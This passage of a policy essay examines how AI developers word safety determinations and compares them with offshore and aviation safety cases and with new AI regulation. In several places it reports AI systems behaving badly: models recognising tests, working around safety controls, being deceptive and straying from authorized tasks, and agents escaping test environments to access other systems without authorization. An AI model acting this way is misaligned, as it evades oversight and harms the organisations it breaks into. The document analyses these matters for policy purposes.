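It is also easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. A few successful attacks would prove that it can, but a hundred failed ones might only mean that the testers used the wrong tools or asked in the wrong way. The model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, even when it didn't say so. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much. Part of the vagueness in "the threshold has not been reached" therefore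 comes from the difficulty of proving that a model can't do something.

OpenAI's statement about Astra is still only half of a safety determination. A model with a dangerous ability can be safe to release if its protections are good enough, and OpenAI is less exact about those in its overview. It says it "significantly strengthened" them, which compares them with the old ones, but it doesn't say what they can withstand. Before the release, OpenAI had been more specific about access, saying that a group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity features first.

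The setting can also change after the determination. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Such agents may create risks that a chatbot doesn't, so the original determination might not have covered them. Adding the appendix was a way to deal with this, and RobotCorp's draft required roughly the same when the software around its agent changed.

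### The five-part test applied

The table applies the test to the wording of five determinations, together with the threshold definitions they rely on.

| Determination | Harm | Setting | Limit | Confidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5: misalignment risk is "low" | Catastrophic harm | This model, no period given | "Low" | Not separated from the level of risk | Not stated |
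| Opus 5.5: no 2× acceleration of AI research | Security threats from very fast progress | Anthropic's own research | 2× | Not stated | A sustained doubling caused by AI |
| Mythos 5.1: below the threshold for novel weapons | New weapons with catastrophic potential | A well-resourced team using the model | Replacing a world-leading specialist | "Some uncertainty" | Partly: the end of the listed weaknesses |
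| Mythos 5.1: treated as able to help with known weapons, with safeguards | Known weapons with catastrophic potential | Users with basic technical training | "Significantly help", then "low" remaining risk | Not fully confident about the ability | Not stated for the remaining risk |
| GPT-6 Astra: meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold | New attacks on well-protected systems | The right tools and access | "Many" systems, without step-by-step guidance | Stated flatly | Repeated failure at such attacks |

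All five determinations describe a harm, and most describe who or what would cause it, which makes them more specific than "the system is acceptably safe to operate in its context". Only one has a numerical limit, and none gives a numerical level of confidence.

The developers are much more exact about their evidence, and readers can often check a model's results against stated limits. For example, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. A third test asked the model to design DNA fragments that would evade the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic had set its "low concern" level at meeting all five criteria for all ten pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen.

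But the limits only mark a result as "notable", and no set of scores automatically puts a model over CB-1. Anthropic combined the scores with other evidence and concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold. It had good reason not to base the decision on the DNA test alone, because the test's automatic grading can reject designs that might work and pass ones that wouldn't. Anthropic intends to stop using it. British offshore operators had exact equipment details behind a vague conclusion, and these cards are similar, although here the developers publish many of the details.

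Some of their claims about behaviour are also exact. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (individual model responses) it checked, or fewer than 100 per million. The company says its monitoring found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception. This is narrower than saying there was none, and the wording lets readers see that the claim depends on how good the monitoring is.

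### How the thresholds have changed

The meaning of "not reached" changes whenever the threshold does. Anthropic has changed its framework repeatedly, and in the August Risk Report it listed updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel weapons. Comparing the definitions in its September 2026 card with those in force in mid-2025 gives mixed results.

The definition for novel weapons has become more concrete. In 2025 the threshold was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and it was hard to say how much uplift was substantial. The threshold is now the ability to replace one of a few world-leading specialists. This is also hard to measure, but it gives assessors a person to compare the model with.

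For known weapons, the two versions are similar. Both concern significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic has since dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the definition and added that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Both changes narrow the threshold, but the second adds another phrase that someone has to interpret.

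The 2025 policy set its upper threshold for AI research at two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic calculated this as roughly a thousandfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The 2× test keeps the doubling and is easier to understand. It is also closer to what people worry about, because it counts only the acceleration due to AI. But when Anthropic states the test in the September card, it doesn't say which period's pace it is doubling. If the baseline rose with each year's progress, AI could speed up research a great deal without ever reaching double the baseline.

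Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, put less emphasis on ruling models in or out of numbered safety levels. There was a case for the change, because a yes-or-no verdict can give a false impression of certainty when the evidence is unclear. But it also makes safety determinations depend more on words such as "low".

### Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that outsiders couldn't tell what result would have changed the verdict. He wrote that the numbers had gone up and Anthropic had decided they weren't yet high enough, and he wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

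The results he quotes from the system card show why he asked. Participants used the model for 16 hours on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours, the model let people do in two days what would otherwise have taken three weeks. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they couldn't have finished in time without it.

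Other results suggested the opposite. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The best-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which suggests that human expertise still mattered. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work, such as citing only superficially relevant research or mistaking small variations on existing work for new ideas. Mythos 5.1 had shown similar weaknesses.

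If the next model raised the estimate from 15 days to 27, a similar proportional increase, you couldn't tell from the definition of CB-2 whether it had crossed the threshold, because the definition isn't about time. A model could save a team a month of reading and calculation that any competent biologist could have done, and still be no substitute for a world-leading specialist. Another might save only a few days but supply the one idea that the team would have had to recruit a specialist for. Feasibility seems more relevant, but Anthropic would still have to decide whether a score of 5 or 8 was enough, and whether it mattered that experts had written the report.

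The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model's abilities. If better tools would have produced better reports, the scores understate what the model can do. A claim that the model is below the threshold may then partly describe the software around it, which Anthropic or its users could improve without training a new model.

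Anthropic could reasonably reply that a fixed numerical threshold would be worse. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2. If the threshold were an average of 3, the verdict could depend on which chemists Anthropic had invited. A rating of 4 could still serve as a warning sign, since no expert has yet given one to a model. One such rating would not prove that the model could do everything in the definition, but Anthropic would need to explain itself if it kept the same verdict after several.

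An earlier exercise shows how much judgement these determinations involve. Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, asked five teams to use Mythos 5.1 to protect crops from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

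On its face, that is evidence that a model can substitute for specialists. It doesn't contradict the verdict on CB-2, because the specialists weren't among the few best in the world, the task was to defend crops rather than build a weapon, and there were only five teams. But a stricter assessor might have given the result more weight, and the wording of the threshold wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

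Mowshowitz was more worried about later models. He expected that someone would eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and that their abilities would then jump. He was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He thought the modest improvement in Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to have been enough to cause such a jump, and he credited Anthropic with good decisions most of the time, though he thought it ultimately made them by feel. His complaint is therefore compatible with trusting the verdict on Mythos 5.2, but it is a reason to be less confident in the same verdict on a model that improves suddenly.

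### What outsiders can check

A claim can be precise and still be impossible for outsiders to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a position paper from May 2026 by four Oxford computer scientists, sorts safety claims by the evidence a reader would need. Its five main types, with examples the researchers made up, are these:

| Type of claim | Example | What developers typically leave out |
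|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in a standard test | The prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the pass mark |
| Alignment training | Training cut toxic answers by 80% | The system used to reward good answers, and the full test set-up |
| Expert attack testing | Outside testers found no weapons uplift above the threshold | The test procedure and the reason for the threshold |
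| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
| Overall risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method and independent access |

The claim that a model "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on a named test is specific, but it means little if the prompts were easy to refuse. The claim that overall risk is "low" is vague, and the reader can't see how the developer arrived at it.

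The researchers also list broader categories of claim, three of which match the forms above: claims about residual risk ("the risk is low"), claims that a threshold hasn't been crossed ("the threshold has not been reached"), and claims that protections are adequate ("we apply safeguards"). They argue that disclosure is worst where the stakes are highest, which they call an "evidential inversion". Ordinary image-recognition results are usually published with the code and test data, so others can repeat the work, but the researchers put reproducibility at "near zero" for a system card's overall conclusions about catastrophic risk.

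That rating is the researchers' own judgement, and it is probably too harsh on the best system cards, in which Anthropic publishes scoring scales, pass marks and unfavourable results. They describe the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the most cooperative disclosure they could observe, which included a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. But Anthropic had redacted important parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders couldn't repeat the tests that its safety claims depended on.

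The pattern extends beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and the researchers say each framework contains safety claims. In the same year, an index of transparency among AI developers gave them an average of 40 points out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosing basic information about their models. None adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a reader often can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

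## Do the same incentives act on AI developers?

AI developers have some of the same reasons to be vague, but little direct evidence shows that these reasons shape their wording. American developers don't need a regulator to accept their safety determination before a release, so they have little incentive to use vague claims to get past one. Liability probably matters more, because California now bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and developers can see others using their candour against them. The evidence is mixed on whether developers write safety arguments to justify decisions they have already made.

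### What the rules ask developers to state

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires these large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can do this in a system card, so a system card can now also be a legal document.

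The law defines the harm fairly precisely. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or hacking without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. But each developer sets its own thresholds for when a model could pose such a risk, and doesn't have to state how confident it is or what would overturn its conclusion. The British offshore rules of 1992 left the same parts of the five-part test open.

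California's legislators wrote in the law's preamble that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Thresholds that each company sets for itself won't produce standardized reports. One developer might set its threshold at helping a biology graduate make a known weapon, and another at replacing a leading weapons scientist. If their models were equally capable, the second developer could report that its model was below its own threshold when the first could not.

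No official accepts or rejects these reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. This gives developers a reason to avoid exact commitments, because a prosecutor can check a promise to apply a particular filter more easily than a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Offshore operators had the same reason when breaking an accepted safety case became an offence.

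The rules on redaction may also favour vague wording. A developer that blacks out a figure to protect trade secrets or security has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. It doesn't seem to have to explain anything if it instead leaves the figure out of its summary and writes "low". Nobody appears to have shown that a developer chose its words for this reason.

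*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is more hopeful. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own practices while letting government bodies check the results. It also lists how detailed companies' frameworks should be among the choices California faces in implementing the law, so the state might still ask for clearer limits.

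New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups it with SB 53 and bills in other states as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This would have set a legal test of acceptability, though one about as vague as "reasonably practicable". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after securing amendments that brought it close to California's law.

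The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Developers that sign the code write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must include a safety margin and justify the decision to go ahead. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which nearly answers the last question in the five-part test.

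This justification goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and developers have to publish at most a summary. A developer that writes "low" in its system card may therefore have told the Commission something more exact. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission had gained the power that month to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, but a developer that expects officials to read its argument has some reason to care whether it will satisfy them.

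### Who the auditor works for

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight companies should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that supervises the rest. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

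The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

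The companies' controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company that had foreseen a break-in by its model could say its controls had worked, because the access was not unexpected. Government officials can be vague too. At the meeting that set these dates, the administration's task force and the companies repeated an assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This would be true even if the threat were immediate but narrow, or widespread but a year away.

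Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells AI audits, complains in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might agree to examine only a few controls and issue a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm would probably benefit from stricter requirements, but the Grenfell certificates support her point. An AI developer that chooses and pays its auditor could try to negotiate the wording of the report, as Kingspan did with its certifiers.

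The federal government has also offered to examine models itself. Under an executive order signed in June 2026, officials can vet a model's national security risks for up to a month before its release (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). Developers don't have to take part, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

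| Rule | What the developer has to state | Who sets the criteria for acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its thresholds, and summaries of its assessments and their results | The developer |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Why the risk is acceptable, and what would undermine that judgement | The developer, but the Commission can challenge it |
| White House accord | A plan for its controls, which an auditor later assesses | The developer |

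None of these four cases requires an official to accept the developer's argument before a release. Nor can any of them explain where the vague wording came from, because Anthropic was already writing that it could not rule out a dangerous capability in May 2025, before the EU published its code and SB 53 became law. Regulation therefore offers only a fairly weak parallel with the offshore industry, though it could get stronger if the Commission starts to challenge developers' justifications.

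### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

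The exception requires both honesty and reasonableness. A developer that sincerely believed its model was harmless but had run no tests would probably fail the reasonableness requirement. These requirements resemble the Omnicare rule on opinions in share offerings.

On its face, the exception protects precise claims as well as vague ones. Suppose a developer publishes a carefully reasoned estimate of 1 in 10,000, and later research puts the risk at 1 in 500. The developer was wrong but honest and reasonable, and it would still have to defend its reasoning to the Attorney General. A developer that had written "low" might never have to, because the Attorney General would first have to show that 1 in 500 isn't low. The law doesn't settle whether such a general statement can be false, and judges in securities cases have often dismissed general assurances as puffery.

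An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the good-faith exception among several amendments that softened the bill. Another amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The smallest company that can face the penalty has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. Several violations could add up, but the fine alone is unlikely to make a large developer change its wording. A court's finding that a developer had misled the public about a catastrophe could do more damage, by driving away customers or helping other people sue.

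The ban also gives companies a reason to stay silent when they can. A chief executive can decline to tell an interviewer how likely a disaster is. But a large developer has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in a system card, so the most cautious option may be to keep the summary vague.

### When candour is used against a company

Developers could draw a similar lesson from a November 2026 lawsuit. Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

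General Motors trained its engineers to avoid words like "dangerous" because a plaintiff's lawyer might quote them. A lawsuit has now given AI companies' lawyers a reason to offer similar advice, and a numerical risk estimate would be even easier to quote than an adjective. But the suit can't have influenced the system cards that developers published before it. Stopping the warnings now might not help developers much, since the old ones are public and a sudden silence would look suspicious.

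In the second event, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Mascellino counts four cases at Anthropic in which Claude models reached the internet and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and mentions that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

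SB 53 probably didn't require these disclosures. Developers have to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. A model that broke into somebody's database without hurting anyone might not qualify. Other laws, or the owners of the hacked systems, may have given the companies less choice about disclosing.

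The disclosures are evidence against the simple explanation that fear of liability keeps developers quiet. But developers may become less candid if disclosure gets more expensive. If a company expects an investigation to cost it €20 million if it discloses a problem and €100 million if someone else exposes it, disclosure is the better choice when the chance of exposure is above 20%. If disclosure would cost €50 million, the chance has to be above 50%. Regulators can keep disclosure worthwhile by treating concealment much more harshly than disclosure, or by getting better at finding what companies hide.

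The Commission may make little progress. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act exempts this kind of testing as research. If they are right, the companies would have prompted an investigation by disclosing incidents that the Act didn't cover.

This evidence shows that AI developers have reasons to fear candour. Only drafts, instructions or witnesses could show that this fear has changed a safety determination, as they did at General Motors. Nobody seems to have published comparable evidence from an AI company.

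### Arguing for a model that already exists

With no regulator to accept the safety argument, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the company that wants to release it. They also tend to decide late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, criticizes AI safety case researchers for borrowing the name from older industries without much of the practice. An engineer on an aircraft project is supposed to start the safety case early and keep it up to date until the aircraft is retired. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model after the developer has finished training it.

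In their view, such a safety case amounts to saying that a model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engine makers test engines by firing birds into them, but their case for safety also rests on decisions engineers made throughout the design. The AI equivalents would include decisions about what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a model whose reasoning is hard for people to follow.

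Timing affects what a developer can still fix. If tests before release show that a model can provide too much information about making viruses, removing that material from the training data would require retraining the model. Adding a filter to the finished product is much cheaper, so the argument becomes that safeguards contain the model's dangerous ability. This resembles Tim Kelly's apologetic safety case. But some developers might have accepted the same argument at the start, since a filter can block dangerous requests while leaving legitimate biologists with a more useful model.

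SB 53 does little to make developers start earlier, because it lets them publish summaries of their risk assessments on the day they release the model.

Feakins and colleagues warn that this approach could lead to the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod inquiry. They don't accuse researchers of wanting this, and they acknowledge that many of the proposed tests are rigorous. Their evidence comes from published research, much of it sketches of how an AI safety case might look, so it can't show why a developer worded a real determination as it did. They also find faults other than vagueness. One sketch claims that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", which a single attack would refute. They object that the sketch places evidence directly under this claim without an argument to connect the two.

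Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects safety cases to have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will reason worse about whether it is. He would rather companies focus on collecting evidence about the risks. He also worries that people are building tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change anyone's plans if they were bad. Such a test is close to what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness.

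Feakins and colleagues think that Greenblatt is repeating an old debate among safety engineers, and that a proper safety case would collect evidence of risk throughout development. Leveson made much the same objection in 2011.

Joshua Clymer, who led one of the AI papers that Feakins and colleagues criticize, has found safety cases useful for his own thinking. Working on them made him notice that a fault could be too rare to show up in tests but common enough to cause harm after release. If a model misbehaves dangerously in one conversation in a million, 10,000 test conversations have only about a 1% chance of catching it, but it would happen about 100 times over 100 million real conversations. Someone looking only for evidence that the model was safe might have been satisfied with 10,000 clean tests. But these are two researchers' impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how writing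 a safety case changes the way AI researchers reason.

### The release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

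This is good evidence that a planned release doesn't always determine the result of a safety review. OpenAI's tests stopped a product that the company presumably wanted to sell, whereas the first round of British offshore reviews ended without a refusal.

It is only one case, and it may have been a fairly easy one. Deception and straying from authorized tasks make a model both more dangerous and worse for customers, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold it. OpenAI also had a replacement soon afterwards (Mowshowitz noted the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November), so it lost weeks rather than a whole generation of models. A harder test would be a model that sold well and worked reliably but might help someone build a weapon. The decision also doesn't show that OpenAI's standards were precise, since managers can stop a release under a vague standard if they are willing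 to read it strictly.

Less than two weeks after the Reuters report, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job.

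In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It isn't clear from the public record who is right. A company that shares unreleased models with outsiders needs confidentiality rules, but it could also use them as a pretext for silencing critics.

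The dismissals relate only indirectly to how safety claims are worded. A vague determination is most likely to become more precise if someone inside the company can safely object to it. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, some of its staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, much as General Motors employees stopped taking notes even though no order to do so could be traced.

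Under SB 53, a developer may not punish employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The law does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, although older whistleblower laws still apply. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments removed contractors from the protection.

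### Why AI is a harder case to judge

Ignorance explains vague claims better in AI than it did in the offshore industry. An offshore operator that wrote "promptly" could have timed its valves, but there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive its developer. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House accord will have the same difficulty, so even a fully independent auditor might describe a risk only as "low".

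Much of what developers publish fits this explanation. Anthropic gives exact scores on tests where its models did worryingly well, and it publicly raised its assessment of misalignment risk. A company that was vague only to protect itself would have little reason to do either.

But ignorance doesn't explain why developers give no range. An AI company could write that it thinks the risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and admit, as RobotCorp's draft did, that it had not derived the figures. It might hold back because the figures would look more scientific than they were. It might also worry about publicity, since a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a global catastrophe would be front-page news.

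This fear of publicity hardly applies to a confidential offshore safety case, but journalists, investors, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can all read a system card. Some of these readers punish exact admissions, while others, such as Mowshowitz, complain when a developer doesn't explain what would change its verdict. A developer can't please both, and calling a risk "low" probably does it less harm than giving a number would.

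Publication also makes AI developers easier to study than oil companies. Anthropic published several system cards in the second half of 2026, so anyone can compare its wording before and after the November lawsuit, and can later do the same for the first audits. If a developer kept running a test but stopped publishing the score soon after someone quoted it in court, ignorance would be unlikely to explain the omission.

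## What makes top-level claims more precise, and at what cost?

Regulators can make safety claims more precise by defining the words in them, as aviation regulators have done. They can also make engineers look for reasons a system might be dangerous, though the top-level claim may stay as vague as before. Precision also has drawbacks, because a company can promise a level of safety that nobody could test, or adjust its calculations until they meet the target, and a candid company may fare worse than a vague one.

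### One in a billion

American rules require any "catastrophic" failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". On its own that phrase is about as vague as "acceptably safe", but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies the planes, has defined it. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, each level of harm has a matching word and each word has a number:

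| Failure | What it could do | How rare it must be | Average chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly reduce safety margins, perhaps injure people | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Kill or seriously injure a small number of people besides the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

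Manufacturers can't choose what these terms mean, because the definitions are set for them. Boeing can't decide that "extremely improbable" means 1 in a million, and it doesn't look worse than Airbus for working to a figure, because the same figure applies to both. A rule from the same month, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardized the criteria across an airliner's systems, including flight controls and engines.

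The number comes from rough estimates. Airliners in the 1970s had about four accidents per million hours, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, and perhaps a tenth of those were due to aircraft systems. That made four per 10 million hours, and the target was set at fewer than one per 10 million. If a large plane has about 100 kinds of failure that could cause such an accident, each is allowed a hundredth of the target, or one in a billion per hour.

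The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so the plane as a whole can be much riskier than the limit suggests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure from a single system exactly at the limit. With 100 kinds of failure all at the limit, the fleet would suffer about ten failures. Most kinds are presumably well below it, but passengers care about the total risk, which the definition leaves out.

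The word "about" also lets the FAA accept three times the stated figure, and sometimes more, for the two rarest categories. The FAA asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions and data but doesn't set a numerical level of confidence. So the definition specifies the harm, the setting and the limit, but leaves confidence largely to engineers' judgement.

The FAA considers a numerical calculation alone generally insufficient. With narrow exceptions, it won't accept that a catastrophe resulting from a single failure is extremely improbable, whatever probability the manufacturer calculates. An engineer can often check whether a design meets that rule by looking at a wiring diagram. For some evacuation equipment, such as emergency lighting, the FAA couldn't define scenarios that would give a meaningful probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests.

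A regulator could define the words in AI system cards the same way. If "very low" meant a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" meant one below 1 in 1,000, readers would have known roughly what Anthropic meant when it moved from one to the other in 2026. But someone would have to be able to estimate the risk well enough to choose the right word.

### A promise nobody can test

Suppose a manufacturer tries to show, by testing alone, that a flight computer fails less than once in a billion hours. If failures happen at random at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). For 95% confidence, the test has to last long enough that a computer exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

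e^(−T/1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 billion hours

A fleet of 1,000 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for 1,000 years without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, such an observer should give it even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one computer on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

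Fixing bugs during the test doesn't help enough, because the bugs that cause errors most often tend to be found first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems where about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers can avoid the problem for hardware by combining parts that they have tested separately. If two computers fail independently, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But two copies of a program contain the same bugs, and experiments suggest that even versions written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If 1% of each computer's failures affect both, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. The 1 in 10 billion figure depends on assuming that the failures are independent,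 which would be just as hard to test.

Aviation regulators dealt with this by excluding software faults from the one-in-a-billion requirement, an exclusion noted by Littlewood and Strigini. For software, the industry's standard called for good practice and documentation, because its drafters had found no trustworthy way to estimate such low error rates. A later standard, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, still offers no guidance on some methods of predicting software reliability, for much the same reason. *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, an official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority couldn't fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, a plane it had certified. A passenger who heard that catastrophic failures were less likely than one in a billion would probably not guess that the figure excluded software faults.

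Littlewood and Strigini mention an argument that a numerical requirement nobody can check does more to "pave the way for future litigation" than to protect users. After a crash, lawyers could quote the figure even though it had never helped anyone decide whether to certify the plane. But dropping the figure is also a problem, because it usually comes from a risk analysis of the whole system. Without evidence that the computer meets its share of the target, nobody can show that the system meets the overall target.

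One option is to design systems that don't depend on such claims. In Britain's nuclear industry, draft guidelines from 1991 barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, such as calls to shut down a reactor. Testing could support a claim at that limit. It would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, as with RobotCorp's claim, but at one simulated demand a minute the trials would take only three weeks. Separate equipment would have to provide the rest of the protection. The limit also removes a reason to exaggerate, since designers get no credit for claiming more.

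### Turning the argument round

Defining a claim doesn't stop people from looking only for evidence that supports it. After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave hoped to counter this confirmation bias by renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that they were about "managing risk, not assuming safety". He agreed with Tim Kelly and John McDermid, colleagues at York, that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is needed.

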